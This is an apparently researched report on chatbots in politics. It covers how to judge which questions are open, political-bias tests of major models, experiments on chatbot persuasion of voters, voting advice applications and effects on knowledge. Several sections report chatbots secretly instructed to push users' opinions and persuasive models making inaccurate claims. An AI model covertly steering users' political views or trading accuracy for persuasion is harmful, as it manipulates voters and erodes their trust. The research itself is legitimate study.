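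So a model needs some way to tell which questions are open. Teachers have the same problem, and in 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand proposed an "epistemic criterion" for solving it. A teacher should present a question as controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If the evidence and arguments settle the question, the teacher should teach the answer. Under the rival test, a question is controversial if many people in fact disagree about it. In a later essay, *Revisited*, Hand surveys the objections to his criterion and continues to defend it.

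The two tests give different results for the claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Millions of Americans believe it, so under the test of public disagreement a model should lay out the case for and against. Under Hand's test the question is settled, because courts rejected nearly all of some sixty lawsuits and Georgia recounted its presidential ballots by hand and got the same winner. A model that followed Hand's test would say that fraud did not decide the election, then explain what the investigations found and why many people still believe it did.

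The fact that people disagree is political information, and a model can report it without treating it as evidence. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. The dispute over the fraud claim is of the second kind. Whether voters should have to show identification is a different matter, because it involves weighing security against the trouble caused to people without documents, and both tests leave it open.

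Both tests also treat abortion as an open question. The public disagrees about it, and so do philosophers who know the arguments, because medical facts can't determine when, if ever, a fetus has a moral claim that outweighs a woman's claim over her own body. But some smaller questions in the debate are settled. Large studies have found no evidence that abortion causes breast cancer, so a model should not list that claim among the opponents' arguments as if it were a matter of opinion. It should also correct a supporter's claim that no American state allowed abortion on request before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, since New York had allowed it from 1970.

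Hand's test has two advantages for a chatbot. It gives the same answer everywhere, while a test based on public disagreement could give different answers on abortion, because people disagree about it much more in some countries than in others, even though the arguments are the same. Hand's test also doesn't reward propaganda, whereas under the rival test a falsehood gets equal treatment once someone has persuaded enough people to believe it.

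Hand's test requires somebody to decide what the evidence settles, and people tend to overestimate how decisive their own reasons are. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, after scientists and the American government began taking the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. A company that trains a chatbot on Hand's test will sometimes make the same mistake of treating an open question as closed. It can limit the damage by calling a question closed only when the evidence is overwhelming, and by having the model show that evidence.

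Philosophers of education have also debated how widely the test should apply. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's main arguments but keeps the test for what he calls "momentous propositions". Public reason liberals would let public schools apply it only within limits that all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Under that restriction, a chatbot might have to stay neutral about a well-established fact that conflicts with a reasonable group's religion. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that the reasons for the restriction support dropping it, and that the restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them.

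There is a good case for having a model state a conclusion when the reasons for it are decisive. Someone who asks whether the 2020 election was stolen learns more from a plain no with reasons than from a list of arguments. That answer is compatible with the information-only rule, because a conclusion about what happened is not a political judgment about which party or policy is better. The rule is harder to reconcile with stating a conclusion when the decisive reasons concern what a country should do. Saying that it would be wrong to conquer a neighbour for its oil is a political judgment, which a strict version of the rule would forbid. Defenders of the rule could make an exception for the few policies that have no reasonable defence, though the company would then be deciding which policies those are. The exception would rarely justify a voting recommendation, since there are almost always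 good reasons on both sides of a choice between two mainstream parties.

### How companies and journalists measure bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A version of GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

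- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions made the answers less balanced than angry conservative questions did. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

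The questions show how hard it is to find a neutral starting point. One that OpenAI labels mildly conservative asks about the biggest costs of an "open" border with Mexico, which assumes that the border is open. Its mildly liberal counterpart asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the south, which assumes that they object to the immigrants rather than to illegal crossings. A model that corrected either assumption might give the better answer, but a grader could mark it down for dismissing the user's view.

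OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in nearly 1% of political responses. The evaluation excludes web search, which chatbots often depend on for information about candidates. OpenAI's election policy, updated in October 2026, still refers to this evaluation and gives no newer scores.

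Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing sides. For example, one asks for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. In later runs, Anthropic reported scores for equal helpfulness of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was still using the same pairs in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

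GPT-5's ratings of even-handedness matched those of the Claude model that graded Claude 92% of the time, which makes it less suspicious that a Claude model did the grading. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two AI graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one did the task and the other only described the issue as complex. Claude gave such pairs lower ratings, which seems right, since the user who got the second answer didn't get what she asked for.

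The Washington Post used a different method. It asked each model more than two dozen questions and told it to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The newspaper also asked every question five times to check whether the answers were stable.

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, June 2026 |
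|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college and introducing single-payer health care. OpenAI told the Post it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude.

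### Why the results depend on the test

The two columns of the table can both be right, partly because the models are different versions and partly because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when each asks for help. A model could write equally good essays for and against the electoral college and still argue only for abolition when someone asks whether to keep it. The 30-word limit probably exaggerates the slant, because a model with more room might have added the other side. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit doesn't explain all of the slant.

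The Decoder objects to the Post's categories because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could only balance its answer by playing down facts. This criticism is fair for some questions, but not for those on the electoral college or single-payer health care. Both issues are contested, and GPT-5.5 took a side on them.

Anthropic's test has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model for giving both sides equally strong evidence. If the evidence on a topic favors one side, an honest model will lose points. Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

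Many researchers instead give models questionnaires written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots and finds that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that several leading models took positions on statements from Danish voting advice applications. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Such questionnaires make a model take positions that might never appear in an ordinary summary.

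A Swiss study gives the best evidence that the choice of test can change a model's measured political leaning. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As in earlier research, the models generally agreed most with parties on the left. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Google's model almost always refused. The other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

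Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals for change and Mistral's model rejected 40, whether the proposals came from the left or the right. Mistral's model also gave consistent answers across Switzerland's four national languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

Some of the models' centrism on referendums could come from memorized results. The votes took place between 2021 and 2026, so the models may have learned many of the results in training, and GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. If centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that had memorized the results would look centrist. Even so, the study is a good reason not to infer from a questionnaire how a model will describe a particular law.

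The answers also depend on who is asking. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, wrote 573 questions and 22 variations of each, and put all 12,606 to twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that they collected more than 16 million answers. Some variations added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and every model's answers shifted to some extent. In the researchers' initial analysis, the Gemini models shifted most, followed by Claude and then GPT. For some groups, the answers stayed close to those given when the user stated no identity, which suggests the models treated these groups as typical Americans. Answers also changed over time, sometimes abruptly and without any announced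 update, so a score for political bias may soon be out of date.

Many of the models refused to predict the winner, but Cen and colleagues could work out a prediction from their other answers. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model estimates that 40% of all voters, 30% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters will name the economy as their main concern. If *h* is Harris's share of the vote, then 30*h* + 60(1 − *h*) = 40, so *h* is two-thirds and the model has implicitly predicted that Harris will win. The predictions worked out from the models' real answers contradicted each other, with Harris ahead on some questions and Trump on others. The models therefore had no settled forecast to withhold, and a user who pressed for one might have got either name depending on how she asked.

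An answer can change with the user without being slanted. A registered Democrat who asks about the primaries needs the date of the Democratic one. But if she asks what a tax bill would do, her party should not change the facts she gets. Adam Berinsky, who is helping to lead a follow-up study of the 2026 midterms, told Hsu that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. Kulp reports that Sarah Cen advises developers to have a model start with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation goes on. A Democrat and a Republican would then at least begin with the same account of the bill.

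## Whether chatbot answers change how people vote

A slanted answer can affect an election only if it changes how people vote. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having people talk with a chatbot about politics and report their views before and after. These experiments cover different situations, though news reports often treat them as one body of evidence. In most, the researchers told the model to persuade. In a few, they gave no such instruction and tested whether the model's own lean affected users. Neither is the same as a voter asking for advice, as Mia Taylor did in Los Angeles.

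Two large studies from 2025 tested models told to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in three countries. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had them argue about British policy issues. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models that had no instruction to persuade. Velez and colleagues, who ran the chatbot service with the hidden instruction about a universal basic income, compared eight weeks of everyday use with a single openly persuasive conversation.

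| Experiment | Participants | Instruction to the model | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | Argue for Harris or Trump | People who talked with the other side's chatbot | 2 to 3 points more likely to intend to vote for the favoured candidate |
| The same, Canada | 1,530 | Argue for Carney or Poilievre | The same | 8 to 10 points |
| The same, Poland | 2,118 | Argue for Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | The same | 6 to 9 points |
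| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK | 76,977 | Argue for a position on one of 707 issues | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, on average |
| Potter and colleagues, United States | 935 | Discuss Biden's and Trump's policies | People who wrote down their own thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden on a 100-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, United States, eight weeks | 3,160 in the whole trial | Secretly argue against the user's view of a basic income | Unmodified chatbot | About 1 point on a hypothetical ballot |
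| The same, one conversation | The same | Openly argue against that view | Conversation about autumn | 21 points |

### Models told to persuade

In the American experiment, participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in the race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and wrote a few lines about it. The model was given these answers and told to argue for one candidate, respectfully and factually, over three rounds of messages. Participants placed themselves between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average shift of 2 to 3 points. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject voters had probably thought about much less than Trump, the shift reached double figures.

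The effects in the table's first three rows combine the influence of two chatbots, because the comparison group talked with one that argued for the other candidate. Canadians who talked with the pro-Carney chatbot became about 5 points more likely to intend to vote for him when compared with their own earlier answers, rather than 8 when compared with the other group.

Lin and colleagues contacted the Americans again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the effect remained. They based this estimate on whether people whose answers had moved during the conversation still differed from their starting answers. But someone who placed the slider carelessly the first time and accurately afterwards would appear to show the same lasting change even if the chatbot had no influence. The researchers accounted for the starting answers, but this removes only part of the problem.

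A simpler check is to compare everyone who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot with everyone who talked with the pro-Trump one. After a month, the difference in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The share intending to vote for Harris still differed by 3 points between the two groups, but the share intending to vote for Trump barely differed. The British evidence for lasting change is better, though it concerns policy issues. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

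Their experiments also compared eight persuasion strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the user added less than half a point. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada, where the pro-Poilievre chatbot gained him 7.2 points in intended votes when it could use facts and 2.5 points when it had to avoid them.

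This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate. The false claims probably didn't cause the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. A model that has to produce more than twenty claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

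These results complicate the information-only rule, because the most effective form of persuasion looks like information. If a user asks about a candidate and gets fifteen true statements in the candidate's favour, the answer provides political information but also promotes the candidate, as a campaign speech would.

It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than older methods. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 people, and found the chatbot no more persuasive. Later work suggests that AI has an advantage over people who argue in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people, in which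 AI systems were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had models urge British adults to support a cause, for example by donating money or signing a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations had sizable effects on these actions. But signing a petition at the end of a conversation is easier than voting differently weeks later, after hearing from other people.

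### What two or three points would mean for an election

A three-point shift on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that three voters in a hundred change sides. If 0 means certain support for Harris and 100 certain support for Trump, a voter who moves from 70 to 67 still prefers Trump. An average shift of three points could come from ten people who each move three points and vote as before, or from nine who don't move and one who goes from 65 to 35 and changes sides. A referee in the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* made a related objection, that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little.

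The question about voting intentions is therefore more useful. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by about two percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. Among people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by one to two points.

In the hypothetical state described earlier, 120,000 of the 4 million voters consult the same chatbot. If it campaigns for one candidate and 2% of those 120,000 switch from the rival, the 2,400 switches move the margin by 4,800 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. If half of the switchers change back before election day, the margin moves by 2,400 votes, or 0.06 points. That is more than the 537 votes that decided Florida in 2000, but much less than the 11,779 votes by which Trump lost Georgia in 2020.

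Even this small effect requires every conversation to favor the same side. If each party had its own chatbot, much of the effect would cancel out. The calculation also assumes that survey answers predict votes, and none of the candidate experiments checked this against actual ballots. The results don't show that chatbots have decided an election, or that they could decide one that wasn't already very close.

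### Models with an unintended lean

A chatbot can favour one side even if its company hasn't told it to campaign. Potter and colleagues tested this in 2024, while Joe Biden was still the Democrats' presumptive candidate. They had 695 registered voters exchange five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Biden and Trump, while 240 others wrote down their own thoughts. All three models favoured Biden, even in conversations with Trump supporters, and the voters who talked with them moved slightly towards Biden.

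Biden's lead among the study's participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%, mostly because of how the researchers counted votes. They treated anyone at exactly 50 on the scale as undecided and anyone even slightly on Biden's side as a Biden voter, so a move from 50 to 51 gained him a whole vote. About a quarter of the undecided participants moved to his side. Average support for him rose by only 1.6 points, from 50.8 to 52.4.

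The models' lean may not have caused the shift. Llama 3 was the most favourable to Biden but moved Trump supporters least, and some of those supporters came to like Trump more after noticing the slant. One participant moved away from Trump after a conversation that seemed unbiased and included criticism of Biden. The researchers didn't measure whether the changes lasted, and newer models have replaced all three, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

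*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports a similar effect on policy issues. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points, on average, towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. People who knew chatbots well or followed politics closely moved about as much as everyone else.

For *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which. Participants' opinions followed the model's slant whatever their party. The experiment shows what a deliberately biased model could do, but it is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary chatbots, whose lean may be much weaker and varies with the question and the test used to measure it.

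### Voters who ask for advice

None of these experiments gave voters a recommendation they had asked for. Atkinson and Saproza came closest. They had Gemini recommend parties for 6,022 German survey respondents and calculated how well each recommended party matched the respondent's views, but they did not test whether anyone would follow the recommendation. No trial seems to have offered a chatbot's advice to randomly chosen voters and then found out how they voted.

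The persuasion experiments can't show how chatbots affect voters who ask for advice, because asking changes the conversation. Someone who can't choose between two candidates for judge has no opinion to defend, and may vote for whichever one the chatbot names. The effect on her vote could be far larger than the two or three points in the American experiment. Another voter may ask the same question to see whether the chatbot agrees with her, and ignore the answer if it doesn't.

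A changed vote also means something different when the voter wanted help. If a chatbot campaigns for a candidate, each vote it moves is a success for whoever instructed it. If it gives sound conditional advice, a voter who switches parties may end up with one closer to her own views, as she wanted. A trial of voting advice would therefore have to measure how well people's votes match their views, as well as how many people switched. It would also have to include local races, where people most want help and where naming a single candidate is most likely to decide their vote.

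### Paid conversations and everyday use

Most participants in the persuasion experiments talked about politics because researchers paid them to complete a survey. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that real campaigns have to compete with distraction and cynicism. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. Their participants continued for seven turns on average when they could have stopped after two, so they evidently didn't find the conversations a chore, but they had already signed up for a study.

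The 2026 trial by Velez and colleagues gives the best indication of how much this matters. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. The researchers chose a basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday conversations touch on money or work. They also added economic news and suggested topics to the service to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised a basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the persuasion group never encountered the subject.

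The effect was small only partly because the arguments appeared rarely. Across the whole persuasion group, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions are spread. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those people, they moved by about 0.07 standard deviations on average (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is much less than the 0.36 from the single open conversation, which was devoted to the subject, whereas the hidden instruction produced passing mentions, typically 54 words long, in answers about something else.

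This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics through conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. It is less reassuring about questions that users raise themselves. In another part of the trial, participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A voter who asks about her ballot is also discussing the subject directly, so a hidden slant could affect her more than the eight-week result suggests.

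Velez and colleagues think that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore hard to influence. That is plausible for a presidential race. But someone with firm views on presidential candidates may know nothing about the candidates for county assessor, and the experiments have barely covered such races.

### Whether a warning reduces the effect

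People seem easier to persuade when they think a chatbot is neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Among participants who got no warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. They also wrote longer and more argumentative replies, which suggests that they resisted the chatbot's arguments rather than just ignoring them.

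A warning about AI persuasion can work without mentioning political parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct a model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the change in belief by about half without significantly reducing general trust in AI. The partisan warning in the other study did reduce general trust. A short, general warning therefore looks like the better choice, although users who see it every day may stop noticing it.

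These results also affect how to interpret the candidate experiments. According to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral, although Nature Asia (2025) describes the participants as aware that it would try to persuade them. An openly partisan campaign chatbot would probably have less influence than the one in the experiments. A general assistant that people already regard as neutral might have as much influence if its developer told it to campaign.

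Some users notice a slant even when no one has warned them. In the eight-week trial, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This gives companies a commercial reason not to slant their chatbots, though the effect was small.

Warnings can make people less likely to accept a chatbot's accurate corrections. Among people who had strongly held a mistaken belief about economics, 34% gave it up completely after a conversation without a warning, compared with 22% of those who had read the stronger partisan warning. A voter who has learned to distrust a chatbot's politics may also ignore it when it corrects a false rumour about where she can vote.

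## Whether chatbot use leaves citizens better informed and more active

Critics of delegated judgment predict that people who rely on chatbots will come to know less about politics, take less part in it, or get worse at working out what they think. Several experiments have tested the effect on short-term knowledge. There is less evidence on turnout, and hardly anyone has tested whether people's judgment gets worse.

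### Chatbots compared with web search

The AI Security Institute surveyed British voters in 2024 and also ran randomised trials. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Participants then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, using either a search engine or an AI model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated all the statements again. The researchers used the other two topics to measure how much people's ratings change when they simply see the same statement twice.

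People came to believe true statements more and false ones less on the topics they had researched, and chatbot users improved about as much as search engine users. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

The result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's beliefs by 0.26. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. So people could have learned anywhere from about a third less to half more from chatbots than from search engines. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the plausible range extends beyond both limits. They found no sign that chatbots leave people worse informed, but they did not show that the two methods are equally good.

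In a second trial, with 1,711 people, researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Participants learned roughly as much as those who used the ordinary version. This is surprising, because similar instructions moved opinions a good deal in the persuasion experiments. Perhaps a chatbot has fewer chances to persuade someone who is looking up facts. In the main trial, doing research with a chatbot also moved participants' opinions in a progressive direction, but using a search engine moved them about as much, so the chatbots' political lean is probably not the cause.

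Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, with similar results. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. ChatGPT users also understood what they had looked up somewhat better than Google users did. Some people can lose out even when the average person benefits. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, which includes a survey experiment with 922 people, warns that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

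These comparisons are getting out of date. Luettgau and colleagues did not study the newer chatbots that search the web, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Nobody seems to have repeated their trial with 2026 models.

### What voters keep after they put the chatbot away

All those tests came right after people did their research, but Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, also tested people a week later. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters, who were about to vote on a higher minimum wage, rent control, and tougher penalties for theft and drug crimes. Each person took a quiz on one of these measures. Half could consult the official voter guide on screen, and half could consult a chatbot that took its answers from the guide.

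When the answer was deep in the guide, chatbot users got 89% of the questions right and guide readers got 76%. Chatbot users were also less than half as likely to feel sure of a wrong answer. When the answer was in the guide's opening pages, the two groups did equally well.

A week later, without access to either source, both groups answered about 66% of the questions correctly. The researchers also asked people to explain how they meant to vote, and GPT-4 scored the two groups' explanations about equally.

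Whether the lost advantage matters depends on what the voter needs the knowledge for. Someone who fills in a postal ballot with her phone beside her needs the right answer only that evening. But if she remembers nothing, she can't argue with a neighbour about rent control or notice a year later that the council has broken a promise. However, the people who read the official guide themselves remembered no more than the chatbot users, so the trial doesn't support the idea that an hour with a chatbot does more harm than an hour with the guide.

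About 13% of participants went back to their source during the week. Those who reopened the chatbot scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than other chatbot users, but did not give clearly better reasons. Those who reopened the guide gave better reasons than other guide users, by 0.83 points out of 10, but did not score clearly higher on the quiz. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help voters understand a measure well enough to answer questions about it, without helping them justify a decision.

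This is weak evidence. People chose whether to return, and those who choose to reread an official voter guide may already be better at giving reasons. Returning chatbot users also gave slightly better reasons than those who did not return, by 0.37 points, and the difference between 0.37 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The study is still one of the few attempts to measure how well people reason about politics as well as what they remember.

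Users' reports of how much they learned are weaker evidence than a test. Users of the German voting advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a typical rating of 5 out of 7. But people who liked AI or used chatbots every day were much more likely to report a large gain. They may have learned more, or their ratings may just reflect a good opinion of chatbots.

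### The record of voting advice applications

Voting advice applications give the longest record of what happens when people let a program compare parties for them. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It reports effects on turnout and vote choice as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and higher numbers mean that users were more likely to vote, or to change their vote.

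| Outcome | All studies (plausible range) | Randomised experiments only (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's vote | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 70 of every 100 non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 81 of every 100 users do. That 11-point gain would be very large for a website that people use for a few minutes. Door-to-door canvassing raises turnout by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points among the people it reaches. The estimate from the experiments alone is about 74 users in 100, with a plausible range of 68 to 80, so the effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain.

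The studies' results differ mainly because most studies compared people who chose to use an application with people who did not. Someone who chooses to answer 30 questions about policy was probably going to vote anyway. Researchers can try to adjust for interest in politics, but they can't measure everything that makes a person both curious about parties and likely to vote, a problem that random assignment removes.

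Experiments have another problem, because researchers can invite some people to use a website but can't easily stop the others from using it. In a Swiss experiment, 83% of the people invited to use an application used one, compared with 69% of those not invited, a difference of 14 points. If using it raised a person's chance of voting by 5 points, turnout in the two groups would differ by only 0.7 points (14% of 5), too little for a study of ordinary size to detect.

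Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, avoided most of this during the 2024 British general election. They randomly divided 3,350 people into two groups. One group had to complete WhoGetsMyVote, an application with 25 policy questions, before they could finish a paid survey, and nearly all of them completed it. The other group answered the same questions but never saw which parties matched their views.

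People who saw their results rated the top-ranked party 1.2 points closer to their own views, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who did not see them. The difference shrank to 0.6 after three days and 0.4 after the election. Their stated likelihood of ever voting for that party rose only half as much, presumably because they also cared about its leaders and its chances of winning. Seeing the results made undecided voters 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for their top-ranked party, but did not sway people who had already decided. Turnout did not measurably change.

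The experiment also helps explain why earlier ones found no effect on vote choice. Those studies mostly counted how many people switched parties. But an application can persuade one voter to switch and another to stay, so the number of switches may not change even if the advice influences both. When Germann and colleagues counted switches in their own data, they found no effect either.

The program's ranking changed the vote of roughly one in fifteen undecided voters, which doesn't suggest that users simply obey it. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compared Swiss cantons that got the application smartvote at different times. Turnout stayed the same, but voters more often split their ballots, picking individual candidates instead of accepting a party's list. That takes more judgment than voting for a party, though some voters may have copied the names from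 their smartvote results.

The evidence on knowledge is mildly encouraging. Only four studies in the 2021 review measured it. Three found gains, and the fourth and largest found a small loss. More recently, *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge* (Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave, 2026) found a gain among young people. The British result is harder to interpret, because the study counted users as knowing which party was closest to them if they agreed with the application's ranking. If the application had misplaced a party, the study would have counted the false beliefs of users who trusted it as knowledge.

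An application that people open once before an election is also a limited guide to the effects of a chatbot they consult every day. The application ranks all the parties, so a user can see that her second choice matched her views almost as closely as her first, whereas a chatbot may name only one party.

### Turnout and other kinds of participation

The chatbot trials give mixed results on turnout, partly because some measured whether people intended to vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used a neutral chatbot said they were more likely to vote, and felt more warmly towards supporters of the other party. Ash and colleagues asked people after the election whether they had voted, and found no clear difference between those who used a chatbot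 and those who read a guide. About 900 people were left in the study by then, so it could have missed a rise in turnout of nearly four percentage points or a fall of five.

People's own accounts are more positive. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, most of those who got political information from a chatbot said it made no difference to whether they would vote, and 79% of the rest said it encouraged them to vote. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz left such answers out of their review because people can't observe what they would have done without the tool.

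Critics count much more than voting as participation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified political conversations with chatbots and found that seeking information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5% of what users asked for. Many of these requests concerned public services and official paperwork. A chatbot that helps a tenant complete a housing application saves her time and may help her claim a right she would have missed. Using the chatbot doesn't lead her to attend a meeting, but completing the form without it wouldn't have either.

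### Whether handing over thinking weakens it

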